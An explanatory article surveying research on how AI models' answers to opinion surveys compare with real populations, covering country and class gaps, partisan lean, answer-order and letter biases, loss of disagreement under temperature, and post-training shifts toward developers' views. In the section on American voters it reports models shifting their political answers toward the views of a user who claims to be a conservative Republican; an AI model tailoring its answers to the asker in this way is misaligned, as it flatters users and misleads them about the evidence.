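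The effect is large enough to matter for the table. If people picked among five options at random, a model that always chose the middle one would score 0.76, about the same as the best of the ten models scored against real Europeans' answers. Wightman and colleagues found that some of the models favour the middle of the scale, and the ones they name are the three at the top of the table. They name Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large in the main text, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large in the appendix.

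The score also doesn't measure how well a model reproduces disagreement. The researchers keep only the most frequent of 20 answers, so a model that said yes 12 times and no 8 times would count the same as one that said yes every time, whereas Santurkar's score would differ for the two. The researchers themselves write that a particular model's score for a particular population "does not carry much meaning". They put more trust in the differences between groups of people, which stayed stable when they varied the questions and resampled the models' answers.

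### Which Europeans the models match

Those differences mostly follow social class. Averaged over the ten models, alignment rises with education, with a noticeable jump between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. It also rises with income. People who feel most comfortable on their household income score 0.0385 higher than those who find it hardest to get by. White-collar workers score higher than manual workers, and unemployed people tend to score low.

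Scores differ more by religion. Non-religious respondents match the models better than religious ones, and Protestants score about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Muslims have the lowest score of any social group in the study, 0.035 below average. This is probably because several questions concern gender equality and gay rights, and most of the models either refuse to answer these or support equal rights. Respondents with traditional views on those subjects will score lower whatever else they believe.

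The largest gap is between countries. Swedes' answers are closest to the models' and Bulgarians' are furthest away, with a difference of 0.09 between the two. Answers from Scandinavian and central European countries are generally closer to the models', and those from some Balkan and Baltic countries are further away. These gaps are real but moderate, since 0.09 is a little under half a point on a five-point question.

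People who spend the most time on the internet match the models better than average, which could reflect who wrote the training text. But people who spend the least time there also match better than average, which is hard to explain that way. People on farms and in the countryside also match the models better than people in big cities do.

Wightman and colleagues also tested whether the answers reflect differences between countries more than class differences within them, by measuring how much of the variation in individual scores they could predict from a person's country alone. The share ranged from 7.3% for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, with the other models between 15% and 22%. Country alone predicted about as much as 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined predicted between 27.8% and 42.8%, depending on the model, so more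 than half of the variation comes from differences between individuals that none of these categories capture.

When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other traits, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. Sweden's larger share of graduates therefore doesn't by itself explain why Swedes match better.

The type of question made more difference. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country was a much weaker predictor on the 21 questions about basic values than on the broader set. The researchers suggest that the broader set partly measures a country's political climate and media. A Bulgarian and a Swede who care equally about loyalty and safety may still disagree about adoption by gay couples, and a model's resemblance to one country over another shows mostly on questions like the one about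 adoption. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country remained a strong predictor on both sets.

### Western, or rich?

Several studies find that models answer surveys like people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies, which supply most of the participants in psychological research. Atari and colleagues treated ChatGPT as an additional country in the World Values Survey, alongside 65 real ones. According to IT Brief Australia's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

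The five WEIRD characteristics (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues tested them separately and together, using GPT-3.5 and 47 questions that people in 64 countries and territories had answered. They told the model to answer as an average person in an unnamed country, then used Wasserstein distance to measure how far its answers were from those of each real population. Each characteristic on its own was associated with a closer match. When the researchers analysed all five together, only wealth (standardised coefficient 0.47) and being Western (0.32) still made a clear difference. The model's answers also matched those of some non-Western populations fairly well, including those in East Asia and Russia.

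They also tested whether the make-up of the training text could explain the pattern. No one outside OpenAI could count how much of that text came from each country, so they used substitutes. The share of a country's people who are online did not explain the pattern. A rating of internet freedom, which covers censorship and obstacles to access, explained part of it, but wealth still had a separate effect. This fits the idea that models learn mostly from places where people can write freely, but doesn't establish it, because free and wealthy countries differ from others in many ways. The model was already old when they published in 2025, but they chose it because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more often and tended to put nearly all their probability on one answer, the same lack of variation that Santurkar and colleagues had seen.

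### American voters

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared the answers of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with those of US Democrats and Republicans on 1,540 Pew questions. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to Democrats' on 57% to 63% of the questions. On the 293 questions where the parties differ most, the range was 75% to 82%.

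These percentages only compare a model's distance from Democrats with its distance from Republicans, so a model can be nearer to Democrats and still be far from both. On a question where most Americans side with Democrats, a model that gives the majority view will also side with them. The lean also depends on who is asking. All six models moved right of centre when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican.

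Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) included the average American as a reference point in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*. They had GPT-4 answer 19 questions from a Pew political quiz 200 times while playing "an average American", and compared the results with real people's answers. They counted people who felt warmly towards Joe Biden and coldly towards Donald Trump as left-wing, and people who felt the reverse as right-wing.

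On these questions, the real average American resembled the left more than the right, and GPT-4's version exaggerated that resemblance. Where left-wing Americans' average answer was 0.10 higher on one question than on another, on a scale from 0 to 1, the real public's answer was typically about 0.045 higher and GPT-4's about 0.075 higher (the regression coefficients are 0.447 and 0.752). Neither had any clear relationship with right-wing answers. The exaggeration is uncertain, because 19 questions leave a wide margin of error and the difference between the two coefficients is less than twice the standard error of GPT-4's.

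The prompt had GPT-4 estimate the majority view, so this part of the study belongs with the guessing tasks in the previous section. Its estimate was to the left of the actual majority view. A user who asked it what ordinary Americans think would have received a left-leaning answer even if any opinions of its own had played no part.

Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short opinion essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and measured which partisan version the general one resembled more. It was closer to the left-wing version on 13 of 19 themes, but closer to the right-wing version on four, including American military supremacy. The other two themes were ties.

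Before the midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, picked the Republican in 92%.

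Local opinion made little difference to which candidates GPT and Grok chose. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. If the models had followed the majority view in each district, their picks would have changed from district to district, and they would have agreed far more often than they did, which was less than 10% of the time. The models also searched the web before answering, and Grok often found conservative sources, so some of the difference may come from what they found. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that the consumer apps declined to give one. The picks are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary users see, but they show how much two companies'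 models can differ when they can't stay neutral.

### The slant that readers see

How closely a model's answers match a group's survey answers depends on the researcher's choice of questions and distance measure. Researchers can also show people the models' answers and ask which way the answers lean. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, collecting 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

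Partisan grievance can't easily explain this, since Democrats had no reason to complain about a tilt in their favour. The perceived slant also doesn't prove that the answers differ from majority opinion, because a reader can find an answer slanted for leaving out the other side even if most of the country would agree with it. A short instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so at least part of it comes from how the models present issues by default.

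Instructions can also increase a measured slant. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a 2026 Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on ChatGPT and got similar results. But removing a 30-word limit on the answers lowered the share with only left-leaning arguments to 62%, and removing all of the newspaper's standing instructions lowered it to 34%. Thirty words leave little room for two sides, and answers that so often give the left's side when only one fits still show a tilt, though a smaller one than the 80% figure suggests for everyday use.

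In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of answers on 20 disputed subjects, such as abortion and gun control, and recorded where each person stood on the issue. The default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick won more approval from the liberal side on average. Grok 4.1's did not, and their lean varied by issue. On a few issues, most of the models' default answers won more approval from the conservative side.

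The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write answers with one short paragraph for each side. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than five percentage points. People liked them almost as much as answers that argued only for their own position; approval was less than ten points lower.

A survey comparison would handle an answer that takes no position on abortion badly. The answer would match neither side, and on a numerical scale it would probably count as a refusal or a midpoint. Yet it comes close to what both sides say they want from an assistant. A representativeness score compares a model's answers with what people believe about abortion, not with what they expect a chatbot to tell them about it.

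## When a model's answers match no group

When researchers compare a model's survey answers with those of several groups, one group will be closest even if the model answered at random. A closest match is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers express that group's views. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) go further in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* and argue that the answers don't reflect the views of any social group.

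The preprint of *Machine Bias* puts questions from the World Values Survey to language models and compares three explanations for their answers: two existing ones, which it calls "representativity" and "social bias", and a third that it adds. Each predicts something different about where the answers fall in social space, the range of social positions that real respondents occupy.

| Explanation | Variation on one question | Position from question to question |
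|---|---|---|
| Representative | About as much as among people | Spread across the population |
| Socially biased | Less than among people | Near the same group each time |
| Machine bias | Much less than among people | Near a different group each time |

Boelaert and colleagues found that models' answers were strongly biased and varied little on every topic, but the direction of the bias changed between topics with no pattern they could link to a social group. If a model reflected the views of well-off graduates, for example, its answers should resemble theirs on both religion and work. Models also gave nearly the same spread of answers whichever social group they were told to imitate.

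This is the most direct evidence against the strong claim that a bias is some population's majority view. *Synthetic social data* (2025) concludes that it contradicts the social-bias explanation outright. That goes too far because, according to Wang (2026) in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, the study covers only four questions in five countries. A model that sided with one group on 60% of all questions would side with it on all four only 13% of the time, so a moderate lean could easily look like no pattern. Törnberg and Schimmel were able to detect a lean of about that size towards Democrats because they used 1,540 questions.

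Comparing a model's answers with those of social groups among the public also can't detect the developers' influence. If a company's rules pushed a model one way on religion and another way on work, the answers would look like machine bias even though the company had chosen them.

### The letter A

Some of a model's tilt has nothing to do with what the options say. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as people's sex, health insurance and income. Like Santurkar and colleagues, they read off the probability that a model gave to each answer letter. They then shuffled the answers behind the letters and measured how much the model favoured "A":

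A-bias = average probability of choosing "A" over all orders − 1 ÷ number of options

A model that ignored the order would score 0, and one that always answered "A" to a yes/no question would score 0.5. Every model had a substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to choose the same letter whatever it stood for. (Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.) The models also favoured "A" when it wasn't the first option on the list, so the label had an effect of its own. GPT-2 would seem to represent a population with too many men if the answers to the question about sex were in the standard order, and one with too many women if the order were reversed.

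The correction comes from ordinary survey research. The researchers asked each question with the answers in every possible order and averaged the results. In the paper's illustration, a model gives "A" a probability of about 0.8 whether "A" means yes or no, so the average is close to half yes and half no.

Base models were left with a nearly even split among the answers to every question. Americans' actual answers vary by question. They divide almost equally on sex, but most say no when the census asks whether a person has given birth in the past year. Post-trained models' answers varied more between questions than base models' did, but they were usually no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, and even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

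This offers another explanation for some results in the previous section. A model whose answers are split almost evenly among the options will seem to match whichever group is most evenly divided. The early base models appeared to best represent people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, who are the most evenly divided groups in their categories on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. The models appeared to be worst at representing people aged 65 and over and widowed people, who are the least evenly divided. The match may therefore show only how divided each group is, not whose writing the models learned from.

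The census is an odd test of opinions, because it asks about "this person" and the prompt doesn't describe anyone. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same link with groups whose answers are evenly divided in Pew's opinion surveys and the World Values Survey. Three of the largest post-trained models, all from Meta's Llama family, didn't fit the pattern in the Pew surveys until the researchers averaged the models' responses across different orderings of the answer choices.

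### Order effects in newer models

Newer models still have such preferences, which are strongest when the question gives no other basis for choosing. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 59 model versions to choose among meaningless labels such as ZK, MP, RV and QT. Grok 3 chose the first option all 50 times. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10, 38 of 43 versions gave 7 more often than any other number.

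When a question has a right answer and the model can find it, the order of the answer options hardly matters. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%.

Questions of judgement fall between these extremes, and the results differ by model and subject. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of policy options. In its two-option arms-control scenarios, a GPT model picked the second option 62% of the time and a Claude model 55%. In its scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, neither model showed a preference for any position in the list. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects in recent models, but GPT-5-mini's answers to yes/no questions shifted by as much as 23 percentage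 points.

Small models are still the most easily swayed by how a survey question is presented. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answer by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models on the World Values Survey in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* and found that all favoured the last option, though larger models were generally more robust. The preference for "A" is therefore not universal, since some models favour the last option instead, and no public expects either preference.

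The 2024 paper also found that a nearly even split remained after correction, but this fits recent assistants less well. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* asked each model each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed, and 82.7% of the question-model pairs produced the same answer every time. The order of the options can't explain those answers, and the problem with these models is that their answers vary too little.

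### How 60 to 40 becomes 100 to 0

Suppose that 60% of a population would answer yes to a question and 40% no, and that a model has learned these proportions, so it gives "yes" a probability of 60%. A separate rule then picks one answer. It first raises each probability to the power of 1 ÷ temperature, where temperature is a setting, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Temperature | Yes | No |
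|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 (always the likeliest answer) | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0, the model gives the majority's answer every time. If someone treated a thousand of its answers as a survey of a thousand people, the minority's view would be missing. Such a model loses points on the representativeness score because it misrepresents the population.

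A temperature of 1 would solve the problem if the model's probabilities still matched the population's, but in assistants they often don't. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was using the instruction but always choosing the answer with the higher percentage.

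The log-odds of two answers are the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so a 70–30 split should give log-odds of 0.85. On some of the tasks, GPT-4o's log-odds exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Restoring a 70–30 split from there would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

Post-training makes the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested proportions. For OLMo 2, an open model with a published copy from every stage, that share rose from 24% in the base model to 32%, 41% and then 44% over three successive stages of post-training. Extra training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more words and symbols, mostly computer code, did slightly better than its base model (17% against 20%), while the version trained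 to follow instructions did much worse (54%). The researchers suggest that when training rewards one best answer, repeating that answer becomes optimal. They made comparisons with base models only for small models, and the base models weren't reliable either.

Yet a model can estimate fairly well how many people disagree with the majority, even when its own answers always side with the majority. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it, it wrote 70% and 30%. They then had it answer 100 of the Pew questions as 100 different Americans, one at a time, and 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the real ones. When GPT-4o estimated the split directly, the figure was 22%.

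GPT-4o is an old model, but newer work finds the same loss. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) studied silicon sampling, in which a model answers a survey as a series of people with given characteristics. The simulated answers kept only about 24% of the variance in real opinions. Opinions on homosexuality in Singapore were an exception, at around 70%, which suggests that models reproduce more of a disagreement when it is well known.

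### Combinations of answers that few people give

The problem grows when a model is compared with individual people across many questions. Suppose ten questions each split the public 60–40, and a person's answer to one doesn't help predict their answers to the others. A model that gives the majority answer to all ten would match only 0.6% of people. Real opinions are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but a person who holds every majority view is still unusual.

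Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested whether simulated people resemble real ones over 100 questions at once. They measured how far each real respondent's answers were from those of the most similar simulated person, and from those of the most similar other human. They then took the ratio of the 95th percentiles of these two sets of distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated people match real respondents as well as another sample of humans would.

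| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey (US) | US election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| Each answer drawn separately from real people's answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| The same, but keeping links between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

The second row describes made-up people whose answers are unrelated to one another, so one person might oppose all immigration and also want open borders. Even these made-up people covered the real population better than the language models did, but they had an advantage because the researchers built them from the same answers they were meant to match. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes came close to the second row or beat it, but none reached the third.

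Llama 3.3 70B produced simulated people who clustered around typical profiles, which left unusual respondents without a match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano often produced simulated people whose answers matched nobody's, because they were further from every real respondent than real respondents usually are from each other.

### When the direction is familiar but the size is not

A bias can also point in the direction society would expect but be too strong. In an early example, the gender study by Kotek, Dockum and Sun, the models' choices were more extreme than both the employment figures and people's ratings of the jobs.

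A model that always chooses the likeliest answer could produce this exaggeration even if it had learned the association accurately. Kotek and her co-authors counted the models' choices rather than measuring the probabilities behind them, so we can't tell how much of the exaggeration arose this way and how much of it the models had learned.

More recent models exaggerate the differences between groups of people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models answer as people with given characteristics. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to roughly 67% in the models' answers.

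Part of that jump may come from the loss of variation. The share that a characteristic explains is

variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

In an invented example, if the variation between groups is 1 and the variation within them is 65, differences between groups make up 1.5% of the total variation. If the variation within groups shrinks to 0.5, that share rises to 67%, although the groups are no further apart. Shrinking variation within groups is only part of the explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found that the models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large.

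That seems to contradict Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models gave nearly the same answers whichever group they played. The studies used different models and questions, and newer models may react more to a label such as "conservative". Each study still found that people within a group differ far more than the models' answers suggest. The larger, more capable models in Chen's study stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest, and often more strongly.

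### What a country's name adds

Wang studied the same problem across countries to find out which part of a prompt makes a model's answers resemble a population's. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey in the role of real respondents, 685 from each of 30 countries. A prompt might describe a married 52-year-old woman in a German city, including her education, work and income, and then ask how she would rate, from 0 to 10, how far most people can be trusted.

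For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers within each of the 30 countries and correlated these averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives Qwen's median correlation across the 42 questions.

| Information in the prompt | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
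| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 characteristics, including country | 0.44 |

The country's name accounted for almost all of the success. Further detail did not consistently improve the match, and facts about education, work and income made it slightly worse.

The simulated answers barely predicted how individual people answered. Within a country, the median correlation between a person's answer and their simulated double's was at most 0.028, whichever model and prompt Wang used. A simple statistical model using five characteristics, such as age and income, reached 0.21. In a repeat of the experiment, random variation between runs accounted for 95% of the variation among the people Qwen simulated from the same country.

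Wang then gave respondents the wrong country and left the rest of their profiles unchanged. On questions whose scale ran in the natural direction, the median correlation with their real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one. If the first result had come only from differences in age, education and so on, a wrong name would not have lowered the correlation. But the answers matched the named country barely better than the real one, probably because the other details still indicated the real country. A simple classifier could identify it from a profile without the name 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

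The answer format could even reverse the results. On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries in roughly the opposite order. The strongest reversal, a correlation of −0.82, was on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only the numbers. When Wang described the ends of the scale in words, naming the country improved the ranking on eight of ten such questions, whereas before it had usually made the ranking worse. The model had misread the scale, but anyone who saw only the first results might have concluded that it had absorbed a bizarre prejudice about which countries are tolerant.

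Wang got better estimates without a language model, by averaging the real answers of the other countries in each country's region. The median correlation was 0.55, against 0.44 for Qwen with full profiles, and the typical error was 5.6% of the scale's length, against 18%. The neighbours' average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. A prompt with only the country's name ranked countries about as well (0.52), so the main advantage of using neighbours was in estimating how high or low each country's answers were. The method requires survey data from those neighbours.

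Both models are tiny by current standards, all the prompts were in English, and Wang tested only one survey. Larger models probably estimate such levels better. In the climate study described earlier, Claude 3.5 Haiku came much closer when given only a country's name, although it was estimating a different kind of figure.

### Attitudes or reputation?

A correlation of 0.52 could mean that the model has learned what people in each country think, or what people say about each country. Text about Sweden includes Swedes' own opinions and foreigners' remarks about trusting, secular Swedes, and both would help a model place Sweden correctly.

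To show why the difference matters, Wang cites *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures* (2005), in which Terracciano and colleagues compared people's ideas of national character with the average personality traits of those populations. People agreed about what a nationality was like, but their shared picture didn't match the averages. A reputation can therefore be widespread and stable without being true. A model that had learned such a reputation would match a belief about the population rather than the population's own majority view.

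Wang leans towards this reading and calls the effect of the name a "country-level assumption". One reason is that Qwen put countries in a roughly correct order but got the distances between them wrong. With full profiles, its country averages were spread only about 28% as widely as the real ones, and its average answer was too high in all 30 countries. If Qwen had learned the survey results, it should have reproduced the levels as well as the order. That argument is reasonable, but a small model that is poor at using number scales might make the same errors even if it had learned genuine attitudes.

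Wang also notes that Qwen did best on trust in the police, parliament and the courts, which people discuss publicly, and badly on health, household income and safety after dark, which they experience privately. One would expect this if the model had learned reputations. However, the private questions were among those with backward scales, so the format may explain the low scores.

However, a country's reputation for distrust may be deserved. Terracciano and colleagues studied personality, which outsiders can hardly observe, whereas corruption scandals and failing services are visible to everyone. Qwen's answers did correlate with residents' survey answers, so what it had learned about those countries was partly accurate. Wang concedes that the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It compared the model's answers with residents' own, but not with what other people believe those residents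 think.

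## How post-training moves a model towards its makers

A model's answers may match the views of its developer, who chooses the post-training material, even if they match those of no social group. Researchers look for this match by comparing a base model with the assistant built from it, or by comparing assistants from different companies. Both comparisons suggest that developers influence their models, but neither measures what the developers believe.

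### Example answers, ratings and written principles

Post-training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict just as it learned to predict text in pre-training. Whoever wrote the examples passes on a view of what a good answer looks like. If the examples respond to "Should we stop immigration?" with arguments from both sides, the model learns to do that, and if they defend immigration, it learns to defend it too.

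In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed this process in four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. At regular points in training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. When they trained a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share rose by one point and the supportive share by 15.

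The chatbot in WildChat was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse or stay neutral, and Bhatia and colleagues think the model's neutrality probably came from training on those answers. If so, the model picked up its neutrality from a company that didn't build it. Developers who train on another company's chatbot answers may import that company's decisions without meaning to.

Ratings usually come next. A rater, or a model standing in for one, picks the better of two answers. One common method then trains the model with this penalty:

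penalty = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

An answer's score rises as the model becomes more likely to write it than it was before this stage, and σ turns the difference between the two answers' scores into a number between 0 and 1. At the start both scores are 0, so σ is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the preferred answer's score is 2 higher, the penalty falls to 0.13. Training therefore strengthens whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones. If both answers defend immigration and one is better written, the model learns to write better and learns little about immigration.

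Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard preference datasets take almost the same stances. Training on one such dataset moved the models' stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by 13 points or less in most cases. They call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. When they built a dataset whose preferred and rejected answers took different stances, training on it could reshape the model's stances.

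A result from a larger model fits this explanation. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a preference for harmless options in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. Training on example answers left the preference flat, but training on pairs of ranked chat answers made it jump. A related model went through the same stages without the jump, perhaps because raters can pass on an expectation only if the answers they compare differ on it. That model's pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning instead of good and bad conduct.

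Written principles let a few people influence a huge number of judgements. A company can have a model rank answers according to a document of principles, or train a model on the document directly. These documents mostly cover conduct, such as staying even-handed, and less often cover which side of a dispute is right.

A company's aim can therefore differ from its staff's opinions. Suppose most of a company's engineers want stricter gun laws, but the company's rules bar the assistant from giving an opinion on guns. An assistant that declines to answer follows the rules without taking a side. If it argues for stricter laws anyway, the post-training examples may reflect the engineers' opinions, or the text the model was first trained on may already have favoured stricter laws.

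### Seven models before and after post-training

The most direct way to see what post-training changes is to test a model before and after it. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* with seven pairs of models, each pair from a different company. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The models read short accounts of a dispute between two countries and chose which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government blames a navigation error, and the other says the incursion was deliberate. Bladon and Bent produced the accounts by filling 79 templates, on subjects from border skirmishes to espionage, with 28 pairs of countries.

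A model that tends to choose option A, or the defending country, could appear to favour a particular country. The researchers therefore varied which country was the aggressor and which was listed first. They also reversed the question, asking which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favours China should choose China for the original question and its opponent for the reversed one. For the main results, they kept only the 31 templates in which the answer reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations.

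The score is the log-odds of choosing China over its opponent, averaged over both orders of the options. For example, a hypothetical model that tends to pick option A might choose China with 90% probability when China is option A (log-odds of 2.20), but only 30% when China is option B (−0.85). The average is 0.67, so the model favours China by about two to one after its preference for the letter cancels out.

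| Model | Maker | China score after post-training (English) | Shift from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, US | −0.96 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, US | −1.01 | −0.7 to −0.8 |
| Mistral | Mistral AI, France | −2.77 | −2.04 |

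Qwen changed the most, from −0.15 in the base model (statistically indistinguishable from neutral) to +2.91 after post-training. Its probability of siding with China rose from 46% to 95%, which is about a 21-fold increase in the odds.

All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it, with Yi as the exception. Bladon and Bent count these six as shifts in the maker's direction.

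Qwen's preference score was much higher against Japan (+4.39) and the United States (+4.34) than against Venezuela (+1.11) or Indonesia (+0.78). Its average score was as high for procedural matters such as airspace as for charged ones such as sovereignty. The preference also extended to invented countries. Among eight made-up names, Qwen favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, while Mistral put Bretherland first and Zhaodong well below neutral. Knowledge of what real countries have done can't explain these rankings. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its score from 3.09 to 1.37 but didn't remove the preference.

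The prompt's language mattered too. Mistral's model disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). Switching from English to Chinese moved five of the seven post-trained models towards China, but Qwen moved away from it, from 2.91 to 1.92. The base models also moved towards China in Chinese, and their shifts did not differ significantly from those of the post-trained models (p = 0.66).

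### How strong the evidence is

Six out of seven is weak evidence of a pattern. If every shift were a coin toss, 16 of the 128 equally likely outcomes would be at least as lopsided as six to one in either direction. That gives a p-value of 0.125, whereas researchers usually want less than 0.05. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives 0.032, but Qwen and Mistral account for more than half of the total shift.

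Two of the six supporting cases are also weak. GLM's base model was unlike the others. It was strongly against China (−1.47), its preferences varied far more between countries, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had already trained it on instructions. Post-training brought its China score close to zero, so one could equally say that the model became neutral. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of 0.04% in English, so its score compares two answers that it would almost never give. Without these two models, four of the five remaining shifts are towards the maker, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven in either direction 37.5% of the time.

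"The maker's direction" is also a loose description of the Western results, since it means only that the models moved against China. The more natural test for Mistral, a French company, is whether its model favours France, and in English it doesn't.

It is also uncertain whether the base models are really neutral. The census experiment described earlier found that base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, once the researchers had corrected for letter preferences. A small base model may therefore look neutral about China because it can't do the task. Bladon and Bent reply that the test works on the Qwen family, since the test that found the base model neutral also found a strong preference in the post-trained version. But that result doesn't show that the test works on the base model. Bladon and Bent concede that post-training may sometimes make an existing preference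 visible instead of creating a new one.

The forced choice may also exaggerate the bias users would see in a model's answers. When Qwen explained its reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, it picked China about as often as the opponent, because it tended to choose whichever country was option B. The probabilities behind those choices still leaned towards China, but the score fell from 2.91 to 0.84. GLM, however, had seemed neutral in the forced choice but came out strongly against China (−2.47) when it explained its reasoning first.

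Because there is only one model per company, some of the differences could be due to chance in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of a small base model that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Overall stereotype scores varied by about four percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by more than 19. Such variation is unlikely to explain a 21-fold change in odds, but it could matter for shifts as small as Baichuan's and Yi's.

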